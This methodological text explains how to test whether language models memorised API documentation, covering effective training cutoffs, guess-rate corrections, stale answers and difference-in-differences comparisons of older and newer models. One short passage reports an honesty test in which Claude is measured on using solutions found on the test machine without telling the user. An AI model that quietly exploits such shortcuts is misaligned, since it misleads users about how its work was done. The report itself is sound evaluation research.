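To find a model's effective cutoff, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured the model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts the text, on every version. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity. For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the effective cutoff was March 2020. For RedPajama, an open model whose training data include a Wikipedia copy from March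 2023, it was the middle of 2019.

Because RedPajama's training data are public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the cause. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the data came from versions older than 2023. Much of it came from Common Crawl, whose new editions contain many old pages. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ only in a few characters or in their citation numbers. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model's training data still contained Wikipedia text that other sites had copied.

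API references resemble Wikipedia articles more than news stories, because providers revise them in place and other sites copy them. A model trained after the release of an API's third version may have read ten copies of the first version and one of the third. It could then give the old parameter names even though the table correctly shows that it could have seen the new ones. A wrong answer that matches an earlier version is therefore informative, because it suggests that the model recalls that version.

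An evaluator could apply the method to archived copies of API documentation if the model's token probabilities are available. Cheng and colleagues got stable results with 100 documents per month but not with 50, so a service with a single reference page has too few documents. The effective cutoff also cannot rule out exposure to later versions. For example, RedPajama best matches Wikipedia from 2019, but it was also trained on Wikipedia from 2023.

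### Exposure after the cutoff

After a model has trained on its main body of text, developers use further data in post-training to teach it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Anthropic (2026) lists public web pages, private datasets and text written by other models among the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, in the model reports on its Transparency Hub. The mix may also include feedback, bug reports and other data that users have allowed the company to use. Any of these could contain API details. A programmer who reports a bug may paste in part of a reference page, and a newer model that writes practice problems may use parameters it learned from newer documentation. Readers cannot tell from a single published cutoff whether all these sources end on the same day.

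Developers can also change a model after its release. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, users may not notice, so Pęzik and colleagues consider release dates a less reliable limit for such models. Some model names include the date of a fixed version, or snapshot, as in `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. OpenAI lists the default snapshot for GPT-6 Astra as just `gpt-6-astra`, so the name alone would not reveal a change. An evaluator should record the exact name and the date of each run, and can repeat a few fixed questions at intervals to see whether the answers change.

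The table is irrelevant if a model can search the web during the test, because it can then look up the documentation and answer correctly whatever its cutoff. This is search-time leakage, and only a closed-book test avoids it. Sending requests directly to a developer's API, with no tools attached, is safer than using a chat product that may search without being asked. Where an organisation shares an account, its administrator can also switch web search off, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. A quick check is to ask about yesterday's news in the same set-up as the test. A correct answer shows that the model can search, but a wrong one does not prove that it can't.

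The answer may also be on the test computer. Anthropic describes one honesty test that gives Claude programming tasks whose solutions it can access, for example in a newer version of the same software, and measures how often Claude uses them without telling the user. Similarly, in an API test, a model that can open files may read the parameter names in an installed client library, even with the network disconnected.

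### Two published arguments from dates

Researchers often use dates to argue that leakage cannot explain their results. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *AdaptiveLog*, which describes a system for analysing logs, the messages that computers and network devices record as they run. A small language model handles the easy messages and passes the hard ones to a large model, which was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k in most experiments. Part of the test data came from the "latest public documentation" of network equipment makers. The researchers conclude that the likelihood of leakage affecting their results is "negligible" because, they argue, the model stopped receiving updates before that documentation appeared.

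Even if the edition was published after the model's last update, its contents may be older. In one task, the model has to give the severity level of a message named `ISIS_PEER_FLAP_SUPPRESS_STATUS`. If an earlier manual listed the same message with the same level, the model could have seen it there, and manuals for network equipment repeat many messages from one edition to the next. Ma and colleagues give no date for either the documentation or the model's last update, so a reader cannot check which came first. The argument also doesn't cover the study's software logs, which come from Loghub, an existing public collection. An exposure table would list the device logs as uncertain until someone had checked older manuals for each message.

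The researchers also report that unsuitable examples in the prompt made the model do much worse, which they take as a sign that it was reasoning rather than reciting. But misleading examples can disrupt recall too, so this result doesn't rule out memorisation.

Høst, Lison and Moonen (2025) make the argument more carefully in *A Systematic Approach to Predict the Impact of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Using LLMs*. They had models match known software vulnerabilities to entries in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The correct answers came from a dataset, dated 12 March 2025, of 296 vulnerabilities. They tested GPT-4o mini, which has a cutoff of October 2023, and Llama 3.3 70B, which has a cutoff of December 2023. Both models were released by the end of 2024, so even under the strict rule they could not have been trained on the dataset, unless OpenAI had updated GPT-4o mini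 in the meantime. The cutoffs also look sound, since *LLMLagBench* puts the last change point of both models in September 2023.

Høst and colleagues nevertheless claim only that the dates "mostly" deal with leakage, because some of the matched examples might have been online earlier. Their caution is justified, since the vulnerabilities they discuss in detail have official numbers from 2018 to 2022, and security researchers had years to write about them before the models' cutoffs. Grigorescu and colleagues, whose work they cite, had also trained classifiers to make the same kind of match by 2022, which required labelled examples. The models could therefore have seen the answers during training, even though the dataset file was released after their cutoffs.

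Another of their results makes wholesale memorisation less likely. In a test on 100 vulnerabilities, the ranking score for the technique used to break in was 0.59 out of 1 when the prompt contained 235 solved examples, and 0.27 when it contained none. A model that had memorised the answers should have needed the examples less, although the examples also show it how the annotators tend to choose, and some of the 0.27 could still come from recall. A stronger test would use only vulnerabilities disclosed after both models were released, since nobody can have published the matching technique before the vulnerability was disclosed.

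## Choosing API items and scoring the answers

Each test item is a question that asks for one API detail and has an answer that a program can check. Good items are ones that a model would rarely get right without having seen the documentation.

### Items that reveal recall

To create a calendar through Google Calendar's API, a program sends a POST request to a route ending in `/calendars`, with the calendar's title in a field called `summary`. The method and the end of the route follow convention, so getting them right is weak evidence of memorisation. The field name is a better test because most programmers would guess `name` or `title`. However, a model could also infer `summary` from iCalendar, an old standard for exchanging calendar data that uses the same word for an event's title.

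| Item | Likely guess | Correct answer | Evidence of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub: parameter for the page number | `page` | `page` | Very weak |
| Google Calendar: method and end of the route for creating a calendar | `POST /calendars` | `POST /calendars` | Weak |
| Google Calendar: field for a calendar's title | `name` or `title` | `summary` | Fairly strong |
| Datamuse: parameter for adjectives that describe a noun | `adjectives` | `rel_jjb` | Very strong |

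Features that two providers have named differently make good test items. For example, Google Calendar and the project-management service Asana both let a program request replies formatted for human readers. Google's parameter is `prettyPrint` and Asana's is `opt_pretty`, so a model relying on convention would be unlikely to get both right.

Default values can also make good items if they are unusual. A model could easily guess that an API returns 20 or 100 results when the program does not specify a number, but it would be unlikely to guess 37.

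Details that have changed are especially useful because the old and new answers come from documentation of different periods. Software can find many of these changes by comparing two versions of a library. *NovelAPIBench* (2026), a benchmark on newly introduced functions in Python libraries, began with 2,600 candidates from 21 libraries and produced 2,330 tasks covering 1,014 of the candidates. It then selected a separate set of tasks for each model. Separate sets suit a study of how a model learns a new API, but an evaluator comparing models should give them all the same items.

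The prompt must not reveal the answer. In *NovelAPIBench*, a language model wrote the tasks from material that included each function's name and parameters, and a writer with that information can easily include a parameter's name in the question by accident. Searching each question for its own answer catches the obvious cases. Surrounding code can also contain hints. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* removed constants such as the request's address from its real-code tasks, along with other calls to the same API that a model might copy. One item can also reveal the answer to another, as `rel_jja` does for `rel_jjb`, so each item needs a fresh conversation.

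### Estimating the guess rate

Few APIs have enough odd names to fill a test, so most tests include some items that a model could guess. The guess rate is the share of items that a model would get right from conventions alone. An evaluator cannot measure it directly on a model that may have seen the documentation, but can estimate it in two ways.

One way to estimate how often a model guesses correctly is to give the same model similar items about a control API whose documentation it cannot have seen. This keeps the model's skill at guessing constant, but the control API's names must be about as conventional as those of the API being tested. If they are less conventional, the estimate will be too low.

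The second way to estimate the guess rate is to give the original items to a model that predates the API. This keeps the items constant, but an older model is usually worse at guessing, so this estimate also tends to be too low. Either error makes recall look more common than it is.

Given a guess rate, an evaluator can estimate how many items the model recalled. If the model answers every recalled item correctly and guesses the rest at the base rate, then

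score = recall + (1 − recall) × guess rate

and therefore

recall = (score − guess rate) / (1 − guess rate)

Suppose a model scores 60% on an API's items and 45% on comparable items about a control API. The estimated share of memorised items is (0.60 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.15 / 0.55, or about 27%. If the evaluator had instead used an older model as the baseline, and it had guessed only 35% of the items correctly, the estimate would have been about 38%.

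The formula assumes that the items a model does not recall are as easy to guess, on average, as the whole set. Suppose any competent model can guess 45 of 100 items and no model can guess the other 55. A model that gets 60 right must have recalled 15 of the 55 hard items, or 27%. It would get the 45 easy items right whether or not it recalled them, so its score does not show how many of those it recalled. The formula applies the same 27% to the easy items, which adds 12 for a total of 27, but the true total could be anything from 15 to 60. An evaluator can avoid the assumption by reporting recall only for the hard items.

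The formula also assumes that whatever a model recalls is correct. A model that recalls an outdated name gets the item wrong, even if it would otherwise have guessed the new name. If this happens on enough items, the model's score can fall below the guess rate, and the formula then gives a negative number.

Small tests make the estimate very uncertain. With 100 items on each API, the 95% interval around the example's 27% estimate runs from roughly 6% to 49%. Using items that are harder to guess narrows the interval more than adding easy ones, because a lower guess rate requires a smaller correction.

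### A benchmark of 395 web API calls

*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure how well models recall API details from their training data. Its benchmark has 395 closed-book tasks, one for every endpoint in the specifications of Asana (167), Google Calendar (37), Google Sheets (17) and the workplace chat service Slack (174). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the tasks and the correct answers from the specifications. The researchers then checked every task by hand and corrected 58.

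In each task, the model sees the name of the API and a comment describing what the user wants, and it has to complete a line of JavaScript that begins with `axios.`. Axios is a library for sending HTTP requests. If the comment asked for a calendar called "Rehearsals" in the Vienna time zone, a correct completion would be:

```js
axios.post('https://www.googleapis.com/calendar/v3/calendars', {
  summary: 'Rehearsals',
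  timeZone: 'Europe/Vienna'
});
```

The test program runs the code in a closed environment that captures the request before it reaches the internet. It scores the method, the URL and the arguments (the information sent with the request) separately. It also checks them against the specification to distinguish a real but unsuitable URL from one that does not exist. In a second version of the test, the prompt contains the correct method and URL, and the model supplies only the arguments.

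Maninger and colleagues tested 21 open models and two from OpenAI. GPT-4o did best, and the 70-billion-parameter Code Llama, from Meta, was the best open model:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Code Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole call correct | 60% | 30% |
| Method correct | 91% | 89% |
| URL correct | 78% | 72% |
| URL not in the specification | 9% | 15% |
| Correct arguments among those written | 89% | 75% |
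| Share found of the required arguments | 87% | 69% |
| Whole call correct when given the method and URL | 77% | 40% |

The scores for HTTP methods are the weakest evidence of recall. POST is the right answer for 182 of the 395 tasks, so a program that always answered POST would score 46%. A model that also knew to use GET for reading data would do much better without having seen any of the documentation.

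The URL scores are stronger evidence, because a correct URL includes the server's address and often a version number such as `v3`. However, the endpoints of an API usually share the first part of their URLs, and a model that remembers that part can often guess the rest. GPT-4o got all 37 Google Calendar URLs right, but they do not represent 37 separate memories. An evaluator could score the shared part once and the rest of each URL separately.

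The argument scores are inflated. Most of the endpoints require an `Authorization` header, which Maninger and colleagues describe as easy to predict, and the prompt tells the model which placeholder to use for an access token. GPT-4o gave the correct value for 95% of the arguments it named correctly, but the task descriptions state the values, so this mostly tests copying. In the team's later tasks from real code, some calls need no arguments after the URL, so the model only has to close the bracket.

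Wrong URLs are informative too. Among the open models whose code ran, 14% to 39% of URLs were not in the specification. Many of these were probably guesses based on convention, but some were misspellings and others may have been URLs that used to work. Slack's specification was out of date in places, so the researchers had to add instructions about later changes to the API.

Maninger and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have memorised parts of the specifications. That is likely, but they did not estimate a guess rate, so the 60% for GPT-4o does not measure recall. The formula would give 56% with a guess rate of 10%, and 27% with a guess rate of 45%.

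When the same team reran the benchmark for *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, GPT-4o scored 58% on whole calls, close to its earlier result, but its score when given the method and URL fell from 77% to 59%. The paper attributes "small quantitative deviations" to minor changes in the prompt and the code, but an 18-point drop is large. A difference of that size between two models would look like strong evidence of leakage, so a comparison needs the same prompt and scoring program throughout.

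All the models in both studies came out in 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models know. The tasks and scoring method remain useful for testing newer models.

### Unusable code is not ignorance

All six Qwen2.5-Coder models and both Llama 3.1 models scored 0% on whole calls in the 2025 benchmark because their code rarely ran, not because they didn't know the APIs. They did not continue the line after `axios.` properly, so at most five of each model's 395 answers ran. When the prompt included the method and URL, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder produced 37% of the calls correctly and the larger Llama 3.1 produced 29%.

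This kind of failure could distort a comparison of models trained at different times. Llama 3.1 came out about a year after Code Llama, but if only whole calls are scored, the 70-billion-parameter Code Llama gets 30% and the Llama 3.1 model of the same size gets 0%. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that the newer model had learned less about the APIs, when it had only failed to complete the line.

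Maninger and colleagues therefore report each score twice, once as a share of all tasks and once as a share of the tasks for which the code ran. For DeepSeek-Coder 7B, the URL was correct in 35% of all answers and in 62% of those that ran. The second figure can overstate a model's performance if its code tends to fail to run on the harder tasks, so both are worth reporting.

A simpler remedy is to ask questions with one-word answers, such as "Which field holds the calendar's title?", because they leave the model few ways to get the format wrong. The scoring program should also accept harmless differences, such as quotation marks around a name, but not a different spelling of the name.

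The 2026 follow-up forced models to write valid code by blocking any token that would break a set of rules. This made the Qwen and Llama models' code run about as often as the other models' code. However, the rules also blocked every URL and parameter that was not in the specification, so the test was no longer closed-book. For a leakage check, the rules should enforce only the grammar of the programming language.

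An open-book run, which repeats the test with the correct documentation in the prompt, shows how many failures are due to missing knowledge. Any item the model still gets wrong is testing something other than memory. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, the small model StarCoder2-3B wrote 42% of calls correctly without documentation and 87% with a short summary of the right function's name and arguments, so missing knowledge caused most of its closed-book failures.

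### Stale answers

A stale answer is one that used to be correct. If a provider renames a parameter and the model gives the old name, the model has probably recalled the old documentation or code based on it. An ordinary test would mark this answer wrong, but in a leakage check it can be better evidence of memorisation than a correct answer.

One example comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its function for violin plots used to have a parameter `bw` for the bandwidth, which controls how smooth the curve is. Version 0.13.0 deprecated `bw` in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. When asked for code for version 0.13.0, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini used `bw`.

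Old names, like new ones, have to be hard to guess. GPT-4o mini may have guessed `bw`, because programmers often shorten "bandwidth" that way. Cases are most convincing when a provider replaced an odd name with a conventional one, because a guessing model would have given the new name. If a provider changed `limit` to something unusual, an answer of `limit` proves very little.

A stale answer also does not show that the new documentation was missing from the model's training data, because the data may have contained more copies of the old version.

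To count stale answers, the scoring program needs the names from every version of the API, not only the current one. *LibEvoBench* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, sorts answers about Python libraries in this way. It calls an answer "anachronistic" if the name exists in some version of the library but not the one in question, and "unknown" if it appears in none of the versions examined. For a leakage check, it is worth splitting the anachronistic answers by direction:

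| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Correct for the version in question | Recall or a good guess |
| Correct only for an earlier version | Recall of older material, if the name is hard to guess |
| Correct only for a later version | Exposure to newer material, if the name is hard to guess |
| Not in any version | A failed guess or a garbled memory |
| No usable answer | A format failure or a refusal |

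If a model gives an answer from an API version released after the model's declared cutoff, either the cutoff or the version's release date may be wrong.

The seaborn example is from a benchmark designed to test whether models can distinguish between versions of a library. *GitChameleon* (2024) had 116 programming tasks, each for a particular version of a Python library. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to 328 tasks on 26 libraries. The prompt names the version, and hidden tests run the model's code with that version installed.

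OpenAI's o1 solved the most tasks, at 51.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 each solved between 48% and 50%. Misra and colleagues deliberately chose versions from 2014 to 2023, which most of the models could have seen in training. They describe the difficulty as one of "control and disambiguation", meaning a model has to pick the right version from several it may remember. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model never saw the documentation.

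The other half of the answers were not necessarily stale either, because a solution can also fail through an ordinary programming mistake. When the researchers added documentation to the prompt, GPT-4.1's score rose only from 48.5% to 58.5%. This was an imperfect open-book test, since the search tool found only about half of the relevant documents. An evaluator who wants to separate memory from programming skill should put the right page in the prompt by hand.

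In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when told about a change that conflicts with what they learned. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries from versions released after December 2023. Developers had deprecated or removed a function in 45 cases, modified one in 128 and added one in 97. All 11 models tested, including GPT-4o mini and several sizes of Code Llama, were trained on older data, according to their declared cutoffs or release dates.

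Every prompt described the change, so this was not a closed-book test. With only a short description, 75% of the answers made some attempt to follow it, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation as well, 93% made some attempt, and 66% of those ran. Asking the models to reason first and then check their work raised the share that ran to about 74%.

Even then, 195 of the 2,970 answers the 11 models gave in this condition did not follow the change at all. The researchers had another model, GPT-5 mini, sort these failures by cause. It classed 32 of them (16.4%) as using only the old function and another 12.3% as mixing old and new. Answers that used only the old function therefore made up about 1% of all answers in this condition.

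That 1% is a poor guide to how often models give stale answers when nobody has told them about a change. The prompts for the deprecation tasks even included an instruction to keep the old function out of the code. Ashik and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wang and colleagues in which models completing code used deprecated functions 25% to 38% of the time. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the gap suggests that describing the change prevents most stale answers. A leakage check meant to find stale answers should name the version without describing what changed.

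The study also shows that the date of a change can be misleading. In one of its examples, `scipy.histogram` was removed and the recommended replacement was `numpy.histogram`, which is many years older than the change. A model that knows nothing about the change could therefore still give the right answer. The researchers count 27 of the 45 deprecation cases as involving APIs from before December 2023, so these cases are poor items for testing exposure to the new documentation.

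Even with the full documentation, the models did worst on modified functions. Their most common failure was to use the right function but ignore the change to its parameters. Changed parameters are therefore good items for a closed-book test, since memory of the old version seems harder to override for parameters than for whole functions.

### Popularity as dose

If models recall API details, they should do better on details that appear more often in their training data. An evaluator can use this to check a result without knowing exactly which pages a model was trained on.

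*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* applied the idea in 2024 with CloudAPIBench, a benchmark of 622 tasks that require calls to Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. The researchers counted how often each function's name appeared in relevant files of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. An answer was valid if it called the right function with arguments that the function accepts.

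| Occurrences in The Stack v2 | GPT-4o | StarCoder2-15B |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 93.7% | 88.8% |
| 11 to 100 | 78.7% | 57.3% |
| 10 or fewer | 38.6% | 24.7% |

The counts are more informative for StarCoder2, whose developers trained it on The Stack v2, than for GPT-4o, whose training data are not public. For both models the pattern is consistent with recall, but popular functions may also have more conventional names, which a model could guess. The counts could also overstate the popularity of functions with conventional names, because those names are more likely to appear in a file for unrelated reasons.

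A model's score on rare functions gives a rough estimate of its guess rate. StarCoder2-15B wrote 24.7% of these calls correctly, and it may have recalled some of them, so its guess rate for rare functions was at most about 25%. If popular functions were no easier to guess, the formula gives a recall rate of at least 85% for them. If popular functions had more conventional names, which are easier to guess, the true recall rate could be much lower.

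To tell these possibilities apart, an evaluator can compare items that are equally hard to guess but differ in popularity. Datamuse's `rel_` codes might work well, because many are similarly arbitrary and some presumably appear in programming tutorials far more often than others. If a model answered correctly on the common codes but not on the rare ones, differences in how conventional the names are could not easily explain the gap.

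## Comparing an older model with a newer one

The simplest way to use models' different training dates is to give an older model and a newer one the same closed-book test. If the newer model scores higher on documentation that only it could have seen, that does not prove it memorised the documentation. Similar scores do not prove that nothing leaked, either.

As with the models tested in RESTSpecIT, a newer model may be better at reasoning and guessing, and two models with equal scores may both have seen the documentation. If the older model scores 45% and the newer one 72%, the scores don't show how much of the 27-point gap comes from recall and how much from skill.

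### Why scores on seen documentation are not enough

Economists have the same problem when they ask language models to "forecast" events from the period covered by the training data. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) proved in *The Memorization Problem* that such forecasts cannot show how well a model forecasts. Researchers want to know what the model would have predicted if its training data had ended before the event, but they can only query the fully trained model. It may get the answer right by reasoning well or by remembering the outcome, and it may get the answer wrong through a forecasting error or by repeating what forecasters believed at the time. Statisticians would call the prediction researchers want non-identified, which means that more than one value of it fits the observations, however many there are, and in this case every possible value fits.

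The researchers told GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after, so the instruction made no visible difference. For the few quarters after its real cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time. Telling a model to answer as if it had never read an API's documentation is therefore unlikely to work either.

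The same argument applies to API tests. A model could score 80% on documentation it has seen by guessing 80% of the names correctly, or by recalling three quarters of them and correctly guessing a fifth of the rest. Adding a thousand items from the same APIs would make the 80% more precise but would not make either explanation more likely.

The proof does not cover tests that make extra assumptions or use other kinds of data. For an item like `rel_jjb`, an evaluator can assume that a model that had not seen the documentation would almost certainly get it wrong. For items that are easier to guess, the evaluator needs scores on documentation that the model could not have seen.

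### Three sets of items

A comparison that can separate recall from skill uses three sets of items, sorted by when each detail became public:

| Set | Public | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before both cutoffs | Could have seen | Could have seen |
| B | Between the cutoffs | Could not have seen | Could have seen |
| C | After both cutoffs | Could not have seen | Could not have seen |

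If GPT-5 is the older model and GPT-6 Astra the newer one, set A would contain details that were public before GPT-5's cutoff on 30 September 2024. Set B would contain details first published between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra's cutoff on 30 April 2026, and set C would contain those first published after GPT-6 Astra's announcement on 3 September 2026. The evaluator leaves out details from the gaps between these periods because they may or may not have been in a model's training data.

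Suppose the two models get these invented scores:

| Set | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| B | 45% | 72% | 27 points |
| C | 44% | 55% | 11 points |

The newer model does better on every set, but it gains much more on B, the only set that it could have seen and the older model could not. Subtracting the gain on a comparison set gives the difference in differences:

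(newer on B − older on B) − (newer on C − older on C) = 27 − 11 = 16 points

With A as the comparison set, subtracting its 10-point gain from the 27-point gain on B leaves 17 points. If the subtraction is valid, those 17 points come from exposure to the documentation.

The gain on C suggests that the newer model would have scored about 45 + 11 = 56% on B without the documentation. Using 56% as the guess rate in the formula from the previous section gives an estimate of the share of items the model recalled, (0.72 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 36%. This is larger than the 16-point result because the model would have guessed some of the recalled items correctly anyway.

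### Why C is a better comparison than A

The gain on C is measured with both models working without the documentation, which is the situation the evaluator needs to imagine for B. The gain on A reflects both skill and memory, so it can be too small or too large.

The gain on A understates the improvement in guessing if both models already recall many of the answers. Suppose both recall half the items in A, and the older model correctly guesses 40% of the rest, while the newer model correctly guesses 60%. The older model scores 50 + 20 = 70%, and the newer one scores 50 + 30 = 80%. Guessing has improved by 20 points, but the score on A has risen by only 10. An evaluator who subtracted 10 points from the gain on B would therefore count some of the improvement in guessing as leakage.

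The gain on A overstates the improvement in skill if the newer model remembers old documentation better than the older model does. Subtracting that gain would then remove some recall along with the skill and understate the leakage on B. Better recall is plausible when the newer model is bigger, since *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci et al., 2024) found stronger and more lasting memorisation in the larger models of Pythia, an open family of language models.

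In the example, A and C lead to almost the same answer, but the two errors on A may have cancelled out. Set A is still worth including because a low score on it from either model suggests that the model retains little documentation even after years of exposure.

Set C has little material to draw on. At the start of December 2026, set C for GPT-6 Astra would cover only three months of new API details. It also has to be rebuilt for each new model, because the details now in C move into B or A as cutoffs advance.

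### What the subtraction assumes

Difference in differences comes from economics, where researchers use it to estimate a policy's effect by comparing places that adopted the policy with places that did not. Lesci and colleagues applied it to memorisation, which they define as how much training on a passage changes the model's ability to predict it. They took saved copies of one model from before and after it trained on a batch of text, measured the change in how well it predicted that batch, and subtracted the change for text it never trained on.

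The estimate relies on two assumptions. The first, "parallel trends", is that if the newer model had not been trained on the documentation, it would have gained as much over the older model on B as it did on C. The second, "no anticipation", is that training has no effect before it happens. In an API test, this means the older model must not have seen B in any form, including a beta page or a forum post. If it had, its score on B would be too high and the estimated leakage too low. The newer model must not have seen C either, because that would also make the estimate too low.

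Parallel trends is harder to defend for two separate models than for two copies of the same model. It fails if B consists mostly of conventional web services and C of specialised scientific ones, since the newer model's better guessing would help it more on B. It also fails if what the newer model learned from B helps it on C. For example, a provider might introduce the parameter `opt_trim` in one API and reuse it in another a year later. The newer model could then use the name it learned from B to answer questions about C, and the subtraction would remove part of the leakage. Choosing different providers for the two sets reduces this risk.

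*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the economics literature, describes several ways to deal with doubts about parallel trends, and three of them are practical here:

- **Match the items.** The evaluator compares items of the same kind, such as optional query parameters with similarly unusual names.
- **Test an earlier period.** A third model, older than both, could not have seen B or C. If the gain from this model to the older model in the test is 7 points on B and 8 on C, skill has so far raised both sets about equally. A gap of 15 points would be a warning.
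- **Ask how wrong the assumption would have to be.** In the example, skill alone would have to add 27 points on B and only 11 on C to explain the whole result. If the items look similar, that is hard to believe.

Passing the earlier-period test does not prove that the trends stayed parallel afterwards. For example, between the two later models, a developer may have added a training method that particularly helps with one kind of API.

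The choice of models matters as much as the choice of items. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried to detect leakage by grouping models by whether they were recent enough to have seen a benchmark. In their first dataset, of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean comparison. With 69 models, the clean group contained only a few old, weak ones. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the estimated effect of exposure was +1.724 with all items weighted equally and −0.777 with more weight on the more precisely measured items, so the analysis could not establish whether the effect was positive or negative.

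Xiao and Cheng got a stable result only when they chose a benchmark released around the middle of the models' range of training cutoffs, so that exposed and clean models overlapped in ability. With that benchmark, exposure raised the odds of a correct answer by about 28%. For an API test, this is a reason to compare a strong older model with a newer one of similar ability, even if the newer one is not its developer's best.

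Using several older and several newer models makes the result depend less on the peculiarities of any one model. Developers do not choose cutoffs with any particular API in mind, so the comparison is somewhat like a natural experiment. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) uses the same idea for stock forecasts, comparing models that could have seen the outcome with models that could not. It also shows that the groups can be very uneven in size. For a date in early 2019, only the GPT-2 models had training data that reached far enough, while for late 2023 six of the seven models did.

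### Ceilings and the choice of scale

A model that scores 98% can gain at most 2 points, however much it improves. This is especially likely to be a problem on Set A, because strong models may already know almost everything about popular APIs. A small gain there is a poor measure of the newer model's skill, and subtracting it would exaggerate the leakage on B.

The problem starts well before 98%. Suppose one set rises from 90% to 95% and another from 40% to 50%. The second set gains twice as many percentage points, but the first gains more in odds (the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). The first set's odds slightly more than double, while the second's rise by half. Whether the trends are parallel therefore depends on the scale. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* notes that trends that are parallel in an outcome will generally not be parallel in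 its logarithm. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that they are parallel on every such scale only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average.

An evaluator can avoid most of this difficulty by choosing B and C so that the older model scores about the same on both, as in the example, where it scores 45% and 44%. The newer model's odds are 3.1 times the older model's on B and 1.6 times on C, so the gain on B is clearly larger on either scale. The gain on A is harder to compare because the older model already scores 70% there.

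A floor is less of a problem if the items are equally hard to guess. When every name in B and C is as arbitrary as `rel_jjb`, both models will score close to zero on C, and skill will account for almost none of the gain on B.

### How precise the estimate is

Suppose each set in the example contains 40 APIs with 10 items each, or 400 items. They are not 400 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that knows one detail of an API is more likely to know the others. If the correlation between items from the same API is 0.3, the effective number of items is

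400 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3) = 400 / 3.7 ≈ 108

The standard error of a score *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *n* is the effective number of items. For the older model's 45% on B, this is about 4.8 points. The difference in differences between B and A combines four such scores. If their errors are independent, their squared standard errors add, giving a combined standard error of about 8.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 17 points either side of the 17-point estimate. This interval runs from about zero to 34 points, so the result is compatible with anything from no leakage to a great deal of it.

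The four errors are not really independent, because both models answer the same items. If B happens to contain an unusually easy API, both scores rise and the difference between them changes less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference item by item for this reason. The squared standard error of the gain on one set is then

SE² = SE²<sub>older</sub> + SE²<sub>newer</sub> − 2 × *r* × SE<sub>older</sub> × SE<sub>newer</sub>

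where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores. With a correlation of 0.5 on every set, the intervals in the example shrink by almost a third:

| Calculation | B minus A: 17 points | B minus C: 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 items treated as independent | ± 9 | ± 10 |
| Allowing for items from the same API | ± 17 | ± 18 |
| Also comparing the models on the same items | ± 12 | ± 13 |

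The first row contains a common mistake. Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small.

The last row assumes a correlation that the evaluator should measure, because recall changes which items the newer model gets right and may lower the correlation on B. A simple way to get the interval is to draw 40 APIs at random from each set, with repeats allowed, recalculate the result, and repeat both steps several thousand times. Each API drawn must keep all its items and both models' answers. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

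Adding APIs helps far more than adding items per API. Doubling the items to 20 per API would raise the effective number of items from 108 to only 119, while doubling the APIs to 80 would raise it to 216. Asking each question several times also helps a little, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers. In Miller's example, asking twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and asking four times reduces it by half, but repetition can't make up for having few APIs. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, because that can change the scores themselves.

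This calculation is best done before running the test. A test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. For B minus C, that is between 18 and 19 points even when both models answer the same items, so the example test would probably miss a leakage effect of 10 points. Detecting an effect that small reliably would take about 140 APIs per set. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that makes such calculations for two models with correlated answers. The library can also correct for testing many pairs of models. Without that correction, testing 25 pairs with no leakage would produce about one "significant" result by chance.

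### Why "no significant difference" is not "no leakage"

Suppose the test had given a difference between B and C of 5 points, plus or minus 13. The interval from −8 to 18 includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it doesn't rule out an effect larger than the one in the original example. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove more generally that when researchers use a small sample from after the cutoff to check a large one from before it, a model that has memorised the old answers can look the same as one with real skill.

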